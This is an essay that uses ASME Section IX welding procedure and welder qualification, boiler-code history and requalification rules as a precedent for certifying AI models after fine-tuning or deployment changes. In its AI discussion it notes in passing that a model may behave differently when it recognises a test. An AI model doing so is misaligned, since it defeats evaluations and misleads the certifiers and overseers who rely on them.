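# Welding Qualification Codes as a Precedent for Certifying and Re-certifying AI Models

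## Why welding is qualified in advance, and what certifying an AI model would mean

Welding qualification means testing a way of welding, and the people who will do it, before work on the real product begins. In North America and many other places, the rules come from Section IX of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. A firm that wants to build a pressure vessel writes down how it will weld, makes sample welds that way, pulls and bends pieces of them in a laboratory, and keeps the results on file. If it later changes certain conditions, such as the group of steels it is joining, it has to test again.

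Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because they test a model before release and then they or their customers change it. Whether the welding rules offer a usable pattern depends first on why engineers began testing the welding method instead of just inspecting the finished weld.

### What inspection can and cannot find in a weld

A welder joins two pieces of metal by melting their edges together, usually with an electric arc and extra metal from a rod or wire. The molten pool then solidifies, making them one piece. The metal right beside the pool gets hot enough to change without melting. This strip, often only a few millimetres wide, is called the heat-affected zone (HAZ). In many steels the crystals there grow coarse, and if the zone cools quickly it can turn hard and brittle. Hydrogen from damp electrodes can then crack it hours or even days after welding.

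Inspectors can use X-rays and ultrasound to find pores, trapped slag and many cracks inside a finished weld. They can also fill a vessel with water and pump it above its working pressure, which shows that it held on the day of the test. But these tests don't measure how much force the weld would take before it tore, or how it would behave in the cold with a small crack in it. Measuring that requires cutting strips out of the weld and breaking them, which makes the vessel unusable.

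Welded boiler drums won acceptance through a test that destroyed one. In 1930 the boiler maker Combustion Engineering built a welded test drum with a calculated safe working pressure of 517 pounds per square inch. On May 2, according to ASME's *#44 Fusion-welded Test Boiler Drum*, engineers pumped water into it until it deformed. The pressure had reached 3,250 pounds per square inch, more than six times the calculated figure. ASME adopted rules for welded drums in June 1931, and that same month the company shipped what historians believe was the first drum built to those rules. Nobody had tested that drum to destruction, so its buyer, a division of General Motors, was trusting in part that the company had made it the same way as the test drum.

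Clause 8.5.1 of ISO 9001:2015, the international standard for quality management, requires the "validation, and periodic revalidation" of any process "where the resulting output cannot be verified by subsequent monitoring or measurement". Mark Hammar of the consultancy Advisera explains that validation means running tests to show the process can do what its designers intend. BSI's *Concept of process validation* (2020), a set of slides from Britain's standards body, gives the reason for this requirement: "Verification often destroys the product", so fully checking every item could mean destroying every item.

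The matching clause for makers of medical devices, *7.5.6 Validation of processes for production and service provision*, adds that faults may "become apparent only after the product is in use". Aerospace firms follow a stricter version, *8.5.1.2 Validation and Control of Special Processes*, in which the substitutes for inspection include approved equipment, qualified people, specific methods and "conditions to maintain the approval". A firm that departs from those conditions loses its approval.

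The rule doesn't apply to every manufacturing process. An inspection guide on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website in 2020 told inspectors to first determine whether later tests could fully verify a process's results. If they can, the manufacturer may rely on product testing alone.

### From exploding boilers to a code with the force of law

The welding rules grew out of a boiler code, which followed a long series of accidents. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson gave these figures in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", a 1992 conference address reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

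Lawmakers at first relied mainly on liability. Britain and the United States made negligent operators compensate the families of the dead, but set no criteria for inspection or qualifications for engineers, and boiler explosions continued. According to *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), a paper on risk that draws on work with autonomous ships, this was because the owners and captains whom the law held responsible did not know how to prevent an explosion. Engineers fitted safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, but Leveson reports that the number of explosions kept rising because nobody yet understood what happened inside a boiler.

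A law Congress passed in 1852 reduced steamboat accidents, but it didn't cover locomotives or the boilers that factories were buying in large numbers. By 1890 the country had about 100,000 boilers in service, typically running at 80 pounds per square inch, up from 30 in 1850. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the ten years after ASME's founding in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

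In March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to the New England Historical Society, the operators had shut down their newer boiler for maintenance after a hard winter and gone back to an old one. The old boiler tore through the four-storey building, which collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. (ASME dates the disaster to March 10, but City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) and most other accounts give March 20.) The disaster led Massachusetts to adopt boiler rules in 1907, after another shoe-factory boiler had exploded in Lynn in 1906. ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write uniform rules and published the first edition, 114 small pages, in 1915.

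ASME is a private society and cannot make anyone obey its code. The code gains legal force when a state legislature, or an agency acting under its authority, requires boilers and pressure vessels in the state to meet it. By ASME's count, forty-nine of the fifty states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code this way. The states' chief inspectors formed a National Board in 1919 to make enforcement consistent from place to place. Where no statute applies, a contract or a company's own policy can still bind a firm to the code, as the welding-blog article *ASME Section IX* notes.

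The code also keeps changing, but a new edition does not by itself invalidate earlier tests the way a change in the welding can. Sperko (2025), a welding engineer's commentary on the latest edition, reports that the new rules became mandatory for new qualifications on January 1, 2026, but that firms may keep using procedures they qualified under earlier editions.

Sources disagree slightly on when the ASME code first accepted welding. The *CASTI Guidebook to ASME Section IX* (Houle and McGuire, 2002) gives 1935, four years after the rules for welded drums, though the sources may be referring to different parts of the code. At first, each part had its own rules for testing welders and procedures. According to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*, Section IX first appeared in 1937 as a supplement to the section on unfired vessels and became a separate publication in 1941.

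The 1941 edition listed sixteen variables for a welding procedure and four for a welder, and a firm that changed any one of them had to requalify. According to Houle and McGuire, George Fratcher, who sat on the original committee, called it "perfect" but said that controlling minor changes was "not practical nor enforceable". Later committees added variables and sorted them so that some changes no longer required a new test. Fratcher's complaint is probably the first objection to consider before requiring a full re-test after every change to an AI model.

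Welding qualification uses three documents. The welding procedure specification (WPS) contains written instructions for a weld, including the permitted range of each variable. The procedure qualification record (PQR) records the conditions under which the firm made a test weld and its test results. The welder performance qualification (WPQ) records that a particular welder has made a sound test weld, and the range of work the welder is therefore permitted to do.

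The firm signs the two test records and takes responsibility for them, even if it hired a laboratory to do the testing. An outside inspector then verifies the paperwork. Qualification and certification are therefore separate acts. Qualification shows by test that a procedure or a person can produce acceptable work. Certification is a signed statement that the work or the worker meets the stated requirements.

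### Leveson's comparison of steam engines with software

Leveson told the boiler story to software engineers in her keynote at the 1992 International Conference on Software Engineering. The historian Thomas Misa (2025) recounts in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* that she drew on ASME's boiler codes and then asked about "Exploding Software?" She worried that companies were putting computers in charge of dangerous machinery faster than anyone was learning how software fails, just as steam engines had advanced faster than boilers.

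She thought standards could save lives. Britain enforced high standards for boilers in the later nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. These figures aren't adjusted for the number of boilers in each country, so they overstate or understate the effect by an unknown amount. She also thought a standard could fail by getting ahead of what engineers know or by falling behind it.

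Leveson's example of getting ahead was N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where spare copies of a part protect against random breakdowns. It only works for software if the teams make different mistakes, and she cited a series of experiments that cast doubt on whether they do. By then, government agencies had certified systems on the basis of the method. Such a certificate may well be worse than none, because people stop looking for the fault.

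She wrote that standards requiring specific approaches "often lag behind" as technology progresses, and that manufacturers may feel no duty to do more than the standard requires. She also warned that firms with a commercial stake in a technique sometimes dominate the drafting of standards. She preferred a flexible standard with general criteria for an acceptable method, together with competent people who are personally responsible for choosing the best available method.

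A welding code is much more prescriptive than that, which is possible because metallurgists know fairly well which conditions alter the strength of a joint. But the steamboat law is evidence against any claim that the science must be complete before a law can work. By Leveson's own account, engineers did not understand how steam forms in a boiler until well after the middle of the century, yet the 1852 law worked. Congress had enough relevant knowledge from a six-year study of explosions by the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, which had exposed popular myths about their causes and produced guidelines for building safer boilers.

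### What there is to certify in an AI model

People wrote the programs Leveson discussed line by line, but modern AI models are trained. The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, together with the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs come closer to what the developer wants. A saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, often a much smaller set, and it changes the weights again.

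Deployment means putting the model to use. At that point, the developer or a business customer usually adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. They may also connect tools, which are other programs the model can use for tasks such as searching the web or sending email. An evaluation tests the model's abilities or behaviour, typically with a batch of questions or tasks and a method for scoring the results.

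Testing does not destroy a model, as a strength test destroys a weld, and copies of the weights are exact, so a developer can test the very model it will release. People can also check many individual outputs afterwards, for example by running code the model has written. But nobody can try every request that users will send, and reading the weights does not make up for this. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an early paper on certifying machine learning, notes that analysts can in principle reproduce every numerical operation in such a system, but that the operations interact in ways too complex for a person to follow the decision as a whole. Like the strength of a weld, a model's future behaviour therefore cannot be fully verified in the finished product, although the obstacle is the number of possible inputs rather than the damage done by testing.

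The same paper describes certification as an independent third party confirming that "products, persons, or processes" meet their requirements. In pressure-vessel work, these are the vessel, the welder and the welding procedure. It is not obvious which category an AI model belongs to. If it is a product, training is the procedure that made it. If it is more like a welder, its answers are the welds, and an evaluation resembles a welder's test. The two comparisons suggest different things to re-test and different times to do it.

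*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats the model as a product and does not examine its internal workings. It proposes judging the performance of the whole system, "similar to hardware qualification", because model designs are too numerous and change too fast to certify one by one. This partly addresses Leveson's worry about lag, but it covers only half of what Section IX does. A test weld is useful in production because the code also lists the changes that would void its result, and a performance test alone has no such list.

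*Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) covers a field closer to boilers. It compares AI with engineering systems that already go through qualification and certification, and concludes that the usual methods of verifying software will not be enough. It does not discuss welding, and a search of one large preprint archive found no paper that compares welding qualification with AI certification. Some proposals would have outside bodies certify AI developers or their models, but a certifier would still need to know what its certificate covered and for how long.

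Welding's approach is hard to apply to AI models for two reasons. First, a WPS specifies the conditions that produce a weld, and a firm can keep to them for years, but the conditions that produce an AI model's output include its weights, system prompt, tools and the user's input. Any of these can change after the test, sometimes by the actions of people the developer has never met. Second, steel tears in a testing machine much as it would in a vessel wall under the same load and temperature, whereas an AI model in use will receive requests that no evaluation contained, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

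## How ASME Section IX qualifies a welding procedure

The tests that qualify a welding procedure under Section IX are fairly simple. Deciding which other welds a test result covers is harder, and much of the code deals with that.

Suppose a shop wants to build a vessel from half-inch plate of SA-516 Grade 70, a carbon steel with a minimum tensile strength of 70,000 pounds per square inch. Its welders will use stick welding, in which a hand-held rod called an electrode supplies the extra metal. They have chosen an E7018 electrode. The "70" again stands for 70,000 pounds per square inch, the "1" means the electrode works in any position, including overhead, and the "8" means its coating releases little hydrogen into the weld.

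### Making the test weld and breaking it

The shop first drafts a WPS. For stick welding, ASME (2019) lists 33 conditions that the draft must cover, including the type of steel, the shape of the groove between the plates, the electrode, the current and the preheat (how warm the plates must be before welding starts). The shop specifies a permitted range or an instruction for each. *Welding procedure*, an article by the British welding research organisation TWI, explains that in Europe this draft remains a "preliminary" specification until an examiner has approved the test weld.

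Next the shop welds two plates together to make a test coupon. It may hire other companies to write the specification, prepare the plates, cut the specimens and run the tests, but it can't hire another company to make the weld. Houle and McGuire consider supervising the weld one of the most important parts of the process, because the shop learns a good deal from it. ASME has a similar rule for testing welders. Sperko (2015) writes in *Changes to ASME Section IX, 2015 Edition* that the committee hopes that rule ensures "a modicum of competence in welding oversight".

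A technician then discards the ends of the coupon and cuts strips across the weld. A half-inch-thick coupon must supply two strips for tension tests and four for bend tests. If any of the six fails, the whole coupon fails and the shop must weld another.

In the tension test, a machine grips a strip at both ends, with the weld in the middle, and pulls until it breaks. The technician divides the highest load by the area of the strip's cross-section. Grade 70 steel must withstand at least 70,000 pounds per square inch, so a strip 0.75 inches wide and 0.48 inches thick, with an area of 0.36 square inches, has to carry at least 25,200 pounds. The test catches a joint that is weaker than the steel around it. ASME accepts a result up to 5 per cent below the minimum if the strip breaks outside the weld, because the weld was then not the weak point. In a sample record by Houle and McGuire, a strip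 from a pipe with a minimum of 60,000 pounds per square inch broke at 58,000, in the pipe wall.

The bend tests show whether the joint can stretch. A press forces each strip into a U shape around a rounded former. With a former four times as thick as the strip, the usual size for this steel, the outer surface stretches by about a fifth. A brittle weld cracks, and a pocket of slag or a spot where the metal did not fuse opens into a visible tear. The shop can bend two strips with the top of the weld on the outside and two with the bottom on the outside, or bend all four sideways to stretch the full depth of the weld. A strip fails if it has a tear longer than 3 millimetres, according to TWI's *A comparison of ISO 15614 Part 1 and ASME IX*.

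Neither test shows how a cold joint with a small crack responds to a sudden blow. A steel that stretches well under a slow pull can snap under those conditions. The Charpy impact test checks for this by breaking a small notched bar with a swinging hammer and measuring how much energy the bar absorbs. The technician cuts bars from the weld metal and from the HAZ beside it, since either can be brittle.

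The code for the finished product, not Section IX, determines which vessels need impact tests. For most pressure vessels, that code is Section VIII. Whether a vessel needs the tests depends heavily on the lowest temperature its metal will reach. Houle and McGuire report that rules added to Section VIII in 1987 greatly increased the number of procedures needing impact tests.

ISO 15614-1, the international standard for qualifying welding procedures, requires more tests than Section IX. According to TWI, a manufacturer who follows it must also inspect the coupon visually, test it with X-rays or ultrasound, check for surface cracks, examine a polished cross-section and, for stronger steels, measure hardness. ASME requires only the tension and bend tests for an ordinary butt weld, so a shop could qualify a procedure that leaves a hard, crack-prone HAZ without measuring its hardness. Neither set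 of tests shows how a joint will hold up after twenty years of changing loads or corrosive contents. Section IX does not cover service life, and Houle and McGuire warn that following it can't guarantee a weld that will last.

### What the result permits

The shop records the results in the PQR, along with the coupon's actual steel, thickness, preheat and so on. It may not revise those facts later, but it may correct clerical errors, note changes in the code, or add details supported by laboratory records from the time.

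Inspectioneering's *Welding Procedures & Qualifications*, a summary of oil-industry guidance, recommends that inspectors check each document for completeness and then check whether the PQR supports the WPS. Houle and McGuire made up a faulty pair of documents in which the firm had tested a different weld from the one it wanted to make. The WPS was for plain carbon steel with a preheat of 50°F and no heat treatment after welding. The PQR described a chromium-molybdenum steel preheated to 200°F and heat-treated at 1,150°F after welding, and it recorded only two of the four bend tests.

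Table QW-451 in the code gives the range of thicknesses that a test coupon qualifies. The half-inch coupon covers production plate from 3/16 of an inch to one inch, which is twice the coupon's thickness. If the vessel needs impact tests, a stricter rule raises the minimum to the coupon's thickness or 5/8 of an inch, whichever is less. Here that is half an inch, and the maximum stays at one inch. Practitioners also get confused about which minimum applies. In the forum thread *ASME IX QW 403.6 and QW-451*, dhannaro (2010) asked whether the minimum for an 11.1-millimetre coupon was the 5 millimetres in the table or the stricter figure. The answer depends on whether the code for the finished product requires toughness testing.

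ASME sorts the other conditions into three classes according to what a change in them triggers:

- Changing an essential variable beyond its qualified range requires a new procedure test.
- A supplementary essential variable works the same way, but only where the construction code requires toughness testing.
- Changing a nonessential variable requires the shop to revise the WPS, without a new test.

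For stick welding, nine of the 33 conditions are essential, nine supplementary and seventeen nonessential. (The counts total 35 because two conditions fall into two classes.) Switching from stick welding to another process always requires a new test.

The classes refer to several code numbers. A P-number identifies a family of metals that behave alike in welding, and some families are divided into smaller groups. SA-516 Grade 70 is in P-Number 1, Group 2. An F-number groups electrodes by how they handle, and an A-number groups them by the chemistry of the metal they deposit. Some vessels also receive post-weld heat treatment (PWHT). For the shop's half-inch coupon, which had no PWHT, the rules are as follows.

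| Change from the test weld | Ordinary vessel | Vessel needing impact tests |
|---|---|---|
| Another steel in P-Number 1, Group 2 | No new test | No new test |
| A steel in P-Number 1, Group 1, such as SA-106 Grade B pipe | No new test | New toughness test |
| A steel in another P-number, such as a stainless steel | New procedure test | New procedure test, including toughness |
| E6010 electrode (F-Number 3) instead of E7018 (F-Number 4) | New procedure test | New procedure test, including toughness |
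| Another class of electrode with the same F-number and A-number | Revise the WPS | New toughness test, with some exceptions |
| Adding PWHT | New procedure test | New procedure test, including toughness |
| Preheat more than 100°F lower | New procedure test | New procedure test, including toughness |
| U-shaped groove instead of V-shaped | Revise the WPS | Revise the WPS |

For a "new toughness test", the shop welds another coupon with the changed condition and takes impact specimens from it, but doesn't have to repeat the tension and bend tests. If the weld metal already has satisfactory toughness results, the shop may need to test only the heat-affected zone.

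A shop that has qualified carbon steel to carbon steel and stainless to stainless still needs a third test coupon before it can weld carbon steel to stainless, because the two metals mix when they melt.

### Calculating heat input

Heat input is one of the supplementary essential variables, and a shop can calculate it from three readings. Volts multiplied by amperes gives joules per second. Multiplying by 60 gives joules per minute, and dividing by the speed at which the arc moves along the joint gives the energy put into each inch of weld. At 26 volts, 150 amperes and 6 inches per minute:

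heat input = (26 × 150 × 60) / 6 = 39,000 joules per inch

The US Navy's engineering command, NAVSEA, gives the same formula in its welding manual. It ignores the heat that escapes into the air, although some welding processes waste much more than others. An article from the equipment maker Lincoln Electric explains why this is acceptable: a shop that changes process has to retest anyway, so it only ever compares welds made by the same process. (Power sources that use software to vary the current rapidly need a different measurement.)

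If the welder slows to 5 inches per minute, the heat input rises 20 per cent, to 46,800. The steel then stays hot for longer, the crystals in the HAZ grow larger, and the joint usually becomes less tough. So where a vessel needs impact tests, production welds may not exceed the heat input used on the coupon. The US Coast Guard applies Section IX to ships' boilers and pressure vessels, with its own changes set out in *Welding and Brazing* in the Code of Federal Regulations. For service below about 0°F, its rules add that manufacturers may not treat this maximum as a nominal or average figure.

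ISO's rule allows a larger increase in heat input than ASME's but is stricter about decreases. According to TWI's *What's new in ISO 15614-1:2017?*, a manufacturer may go up to 25 per cent above the tested heat input where impact requirements apply, and up to 25 per cent below it where hardness requirements apply. For this coupon, the limits are 48,750 and 29,250 joules per inch. The slow weld at 46,800 would therefore be acceptable under ISO's rule but would need a new toughness test under ASME's. ISO sets a lower limit because a weld made with too little heat cools quickly enough to harden.

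### Why one coupon can stand for other welds

A shop may weld one-inch plate after testing half-inch plate because metallurgists know roughly how thickness affects a weld. Thick plate draws heat away from the joint faster than thin plate, so the metal may harden as it cools. Preheating slows the cooling and gives hydrogen time to escape. A large drop in preheat therefore requires a new test for any vessel, while a large rise in the temperature between passes requires one only where toughness matters.

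Hydrogen also helps explain why the shop can't swap its E7018 electrode for an E6010. The coating of an E6010 is 3 to 7 per cent moisture by weight, while the limit for a standard E7018 is 0.6 per cent as manufactured. The arc breaks down the moisture and releases hydrogen into the molten metal.

The rule for heat treatment shows how precise this knowledge can be, because its exception depends on knowing how steel changes at different temperatures. *Summary of Changes to ASME Section IX, 2025 Edition* (Sperko, 2025) explains that steel loses toughness if it spends a long time just below the temperature at which its crystals start to rearrange. Where toughness matters, the shop must therefore heat the coupon for at least 80 per cent of the time it will heat the production weld. Above a higher temperature, the crystals rearrange completely and form a new structure as the steel cools. The time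 spent there doesn't affect the result, so the 2025 edition clarifies that the 80 per cent rule doesn't apply.

Similarly, one steel can represent others in its family because steels with similar compositions and properties respond alike to heating and cooling. In 2017, ISO's committee extended this principle to some American carbon steels, which may contain up to 0.30 per cent carbon, more than their European counterparts. Carbon makes steel more likely to harden, which makes it more difficult to weld. The committee decided that a test on one of these American steels should also qualify European steels of equal or lower strength, because anyone who can weld the more difficult steel by a given method can expect the easier one to turn out at least as well.

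Metallurgy does not determine how wide a range is, though. ASME allows preheat to fall by 55°C (100°F) before a firm has to retest. In TWI's comparison, which used the 2012 version of the ISO standard, ISO allowed no drop. ISO also required a new test when a firm switched from manual to automatic welding, a change ASME treats as nonessential. Both committees had the same science available, so these differences must reflect different judgements about risk and cost. ISO's committee looked into merging the two standards but found them too different.

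A rule might let developers fine-tune an AI model on a certain number of examples before repeating a safety evaluation. Setting that number would require the same two things: knowledge of how behaviour changes with further training, without which the number would be a guess, and a decision about how much change to accept.

### How the list of variables grew

The sixteen procedure variables of 1941 went onto a mandatory form whose blanks the firm filled in one after another. ASME made the form optional in 1952, and in 1974 it rewrote the section and divided the variables into the present three classes. Before then, firms had to apply the toughness rules to every procedure, although few vessels needed tough welds. (Houle and McGuire are inconsistent on whether nonessential variables also date from 1974 or existed earlier.)

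By 1998 there were more than 200 variables, many with several conditions attached. This figure overstates the burden on any one firm, because it covers 13 welding processes plus special ones, and a shop that only does stick welding can ignore most of the variables. Houle, who sat on the committee for nearly thirty years, thought the additions made the code easier to use because they settled questions that users kept asking.

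At least one variable came from existing paperwork rather than a finding about metal. Houle and McGuire recall that the committee used its members' own company forms as a model. All of those forms had a space for the type of joint, so the committee agreed that a change in the type of groove should be a variable. It later turned out that a shop could change the groove type without a new test. An early list of variables for AI models might also start with whatever developers already write down, and include some that don't matter.

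The code can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a condition that matters, which is harder to notice. For example, welders often weave, moving the electrode from side to side as they advance. The 2019 table lists the choice between weaving and running a straight bead as nonessential, even for vessels that need impact tests. The 2025 edition added a supplementary essential variable, QW-410.92, to address this oversight.

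The problem was how firms measured speed. Sperko gives the example of a welder who completes 2 inches of joint in a minute while weaving back and forth eight times in a path 1¼ inches wide. By the traditional method, the travel speed is 2 inches per minute. But the electrode covers 8 × 1¼ × 2 = 20 inches in that minute, so its speed is 20 inches per minute. At 26 volts and 150 amperes, the heat input is 117,000 joules per inch using the first speed and 11,700 using the second.

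This matters because a wide weave leaves a much narrower HAZ than a straight bead with the same calculated heat input, and narrow zones lose less toughness. A shop could weave its coupon, pass the impact tests and record 117,000 joules per inch as its limit. Its welders could then run straight beads at that heat input in production, creating a wide, untested HAZ. Under the new rule, a shop whose coupon has beads more than an inch wide must calculate heat input from the electrode's actual path, which gives a much lower limit. Sperko advises avoiding wide beads on the coupon.

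Specialists had known for decades that weaving affected toughness. Houle and McGuire's 2002 guidebook lists a change from straight beads to weaving among the ways to raise heat input and lose toughness. They were worried about weaving in production, whereas QW-410.92 deals with weaving in the test. To persuade the committee, Sperko had a fabricator weld coupons with narrow and wide weaves and cut them open. The published photograph clearly shows the width of the heated zones, but in July 2025 an engineer at Lincoln Electric was still preparing the paper comparing their toughness. The committee also accidentally applied the variable to protective overlays, whose formula already allowed for weaving, and had to plan a correction.

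Like other changes in a new edition, QW-410.92 leaves older qualifications valid, provided firms also meet the current construction code. But if a firm wants to update an old WPS to the current edition, QG-108 requires the old PQR to contain every essential variable in the new list, and every supplementary one where toughness requirements apply. A shop that never recorded the width of its welder's weave may need a new coupon to do this.

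Because of this tolerance, firms working under the 2001 edition could still use records that met the 1962 rules. Houle and McGuire advised them to consider requalifying when ASME added a technically sound variable, but the code did not require it. ISO takes the same position on its own older tests. Accepting old records spares industry the cost of breaking thousands of new coupons every two years, but it probably also keeps some procedures with a known weakness in use.

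Some changes affect only the paperwork. The 2025 edition moved a cobalt alloy from P-Number 49 to a new P-Number 81. Firms that weld it have to correct their documents and sign the PQR again, but they don't have to test anything because the metal is the same.

### Who answers for the result

The manufacturer signs the PQR. The sample form in ASME (2019) ends with the words "We certify that the statements in this record are correct" and a declaration that the firm made and tested the welds as Section IX requires. An outside inspector, called an Authorized Inspector, checks the paperwork and should put an agreement on file before production starts. The inspector can catch a missing bend test or a mismatched steel this way, but would have a harder time catching a firm that made up its numbers.

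ASME also certifies the firm. Only a manufacturer with an ASME-accredited quality system may put the ASME stamp on a vessel. Sperko Engineering's *ASME Section IX Articles* puts the price of a first certificate at roughly $40,000, including the code books, the fee, a demonstration vessel, Sperko's help and an audit by an ASME consultant and a supervisor from the inspection agency. Firms renew the certificate every three years, at around $8,000 for the audit and $10,000 for new books. The renewal checks the firm's system as a whole. A PQR has no expiry date, so a firm can keep renewing its certificate without retesting its old procedures.

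The European Union relies less on the manufacturer's word and requires a third party to approve the welding procedures for equipment in the three higher hazard categories of its Pressure Equipment Directive. The manufacturer may choose a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) or another third party that a member state recognises for this work.

An ASME-style test also counts for less under the Directive. ISO's *Specification and qualification of welding procedures for metallic materials* (2017) has two levels of test. Level 1 is based on Section IX, and Level 2 on ISO's own, more extensive programme. Only Level 2 can give a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume the procedure meets the Directive's safety requirements unless they find otherwise. A Level 2 test automatically satisfies Level 1, but a Level 1 test doesn't satisfy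 Level 2.

Outside approval can involve different amounts of scrutiny. The earlier ISO standard required an examiner to witness the welding and testing. The 2017 version requires the examiner to "verify" them, which the committee has explained means being present but not necessarily watching every pass on a thick plate. The examiner must also confirm that the record is true. ISO does not require the examiner to come from outside the company, so any such requirement has to come from the Directive or the customer's contract.

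### Sharing procedures and testing the production weld

ASME lets separate divisions of one organisation share a qualified procedure. It did not let firms borrow one from outside until 2000, when it accepted seventeen standard procedures from the American Welding Society. The society and its research partner had planned to test such procedures extensively in national laboratories, but couldn't afford to. Instead, they asked companies for copies of their existing procedure qualification records (PQRs) and eventually collected thousands. ASME still worried that a firm might not know how to use a borrowed procedure, so each firm must first weld and test its own demonstration coupon.

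The Coast Guard is stricter. A manufacturer must submit its WPS and test results to the local officer in charge of marine inspection for approval, and must announce its tests in advance so that an inspector can attend. The manufacturer can't transfer the approval to another company or to another of its own plants. For six common types of electrode, the approval covers only the exact type, size and brand used in the test. Section IX doesn't restrict the brand for ordinary stick welding.

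These restrictions make the test more like the production weld, and the Coast Guard makes it closer still with production test plates. For many vessels, the manufacturer has to attach a pair of small plates to the end of a lengthwise seam, so that the groove continues from the vessel into the plates. The welder welds across the join without stopping. The plates are the same type of steel and the same thickness as the vessel, and they get the same heat treatment. The manufacturer then cuts them off and tests strips from them. If several welders worked on the vessel, the marine inspector chooses which one makes the test plates.

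A procedure coupon may be decades old by the time a shop builds a vessel, but a test plate reflects the electrodes, equipment and workmanship of that week. Test plates cost more because the manufacturer has to keep making and breaking them. The Coast Guard requires at least one set of plates for each vessel in Class I, its highest class, and one set for every 50 feet of weld on larger ones, so a vessel with 100 feet of seam needs two. When a manufacturer builds several small vessels in a row from similar plate, one set can cover 50 feet of weld across all of them. The interval for Class II is 300 feet, and Class III vessels need no plates.

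The Coast Guard also waives the plates for vessels of P-Number 1 steel if the manufacturer fully X-rays every welded joint, unless the vessel needs toughness tests. The half-inch SA-516 vessel could therefore go without the plates in ordinary service but not in very cold service, where an X-ray would not show how brittle the steel had become. As of July 2026, the Coast Guard's regulations still referred to the 2019 edition of Section IX, so the new weaving rule did not yet apply to the vessels they cover.

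## How welders are tested, and when their qualification lapses

When a shop qualifies its procedure for half-inch SA-516 plate, it learns that the steel, electrode and preheat it chose can produce a strong joint, but not whether a newly hired welder can make one. In stick welding, the welder has to hold a short, steady arc by hand while the electrode burns away. A welder who does this badly can trap slag in the joint or fail to melt the edge of the plate, even with the right materials and settings.

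Section IX therefore requires a separate test for the welder. The PQR shows what properties the weld can have, and the WPQ shows that a particular welder can deposit sound metal. Structure magazine (2014) defines soundness as how free the weld metal is from flaws.

### What the welder has to do

The welder makes a test coupon by following a WPS that the shop has already qualified. MCAA (2016), a set of rules for pipe welders published by an American contractors' association, requires the welder to follow the WPS "in every respect", except that the shop may leave out post-weld heat treatment. This exception makes sense because the heat treatment begins after the welder has finished.

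A technician inspects the weld on a welder's half-inch coupon by eye, then bends two strips cut from it. The technician doesn't pull the coupon apart to measure its strength, because the procedure test has already shown how strong a sound weld of this kind will be.

A shop can also have the weld X-rayed or examined with ultrasound instead of bending it. According to *Welder Performance Qualification As Per ASME Section IX*, a practitioner's guide, the examination must cover at least 150 millimetres of weld, which can be the first the welder deposits on a real vessel. Its author uses this method whenever possible because it is less trouble. A welder may then start on the product before passing any test, so the guide recommends the method for welders the shop already trusts.

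A welder who makes a successful procedure coupon qualifies at the same time, so a new shop with no procedures can make one fewer coupon. The 2021 edition narrowed this rule for fillet welds, which fill the corner between two pieces of metal. A welder who qualifies on a fillet-weld procedure coupon may now make only fillet welds that don't hold pressure.

### Why the welder's variables differ from the procedure's

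For stick welding, ASME lists seven essential variables for the welder, against 33 conditions of all classes for the procedure:

- the position of the joint;
- whether a vertical weld runs upward or downward;
- the F-number of the electrode;
- the thickness of the deposited metal;
- the diameter of the pipe;
- the P-number of the steel, with some exceptions;
- the removal of backing, which is material behind the joint that supports the molten metal.

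A change of welding process also requires a new test. Most of the seven affect how hard the weld is to make. Molten metal sags when the joint is vertical or overhead, and on a small pipe the welder has to keep changing the angle of the electrode. Without backing, the first pass has to join the two edges without falling through the gap. (A joint welded from both sides counts as having backing.)

A change can matter for the procedure but not for the welder, or vice versa. In the table below, the shop and its welder have both passed tests on half-inch plate, in the flat position, with an E7018 electrode and backing.

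| Change in production | Does the procedure need a new test? | Does the welder need a new test? |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical joint instead of flat | No, revise the WPS | Yes |
| No backing | No, revise the WPS | Yes |
| E6010 electrode instead of E7018, still with backing | Yes | No |
| Two-inch plate instead of half-inch | Yes | No, if the welder's coupon had at least three layers |
| Preheat more than 100°F lower | Yes | No |
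| Adding PWHT | Yes | No |

A welder who passes with an E7018 electrode may also use an E6010, or any other electrode in F-Numbers 1 to 4, as long as the joint has backing. Passing with an E6010 doesn't qualify the welder to use an E7018. On joints without backing, a pass with one of these groups doesn't cover any of the others.

The committee could make the two lists so different because it could mostly separate the metallurgy from the handwork. Preheat changes the structure of the steel, so it belongs on the procedure's list. But *How to Write a Welder Performance Qualification Record* argues that welding plate heated to 300°F also takes some skill, and describes a shop where every welder makes the test coupon with preheat even though Section IX doesn't require it. Unlike ASME's rules, the Coast Guard's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations make the removal of backing an essential variable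 for the procedure as well as for the welder.

Once qualified, a welder may use any of the shop's qualified procedures that stay within these limits. A welder who tested with one WPS may therefore use another with a different preheat without being tested on whether they can follow it.

### A flat-position welder and a vertical seam

Suppose the welder in the table has passed only the flat plate test (1G). The shop decides to assemble its next vessel upright, so the lengthwise seam runs vertically. The shop can add the vertical position to the WPS without another procedure test, but the 1G test doesn't qualify the welder to make that seam.

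The welder needs the 3G test, in which the plates stand upright and the groove runs up and down. Passing it qualifies the welder for flat and vertical groove welds on plate and on pipe more than 24 inches across. The welder also needs the 2G test for the horizontal seams around the upright vessel, and the 4G test for overhead work. Someone who has passed all three may weld plate in every position.

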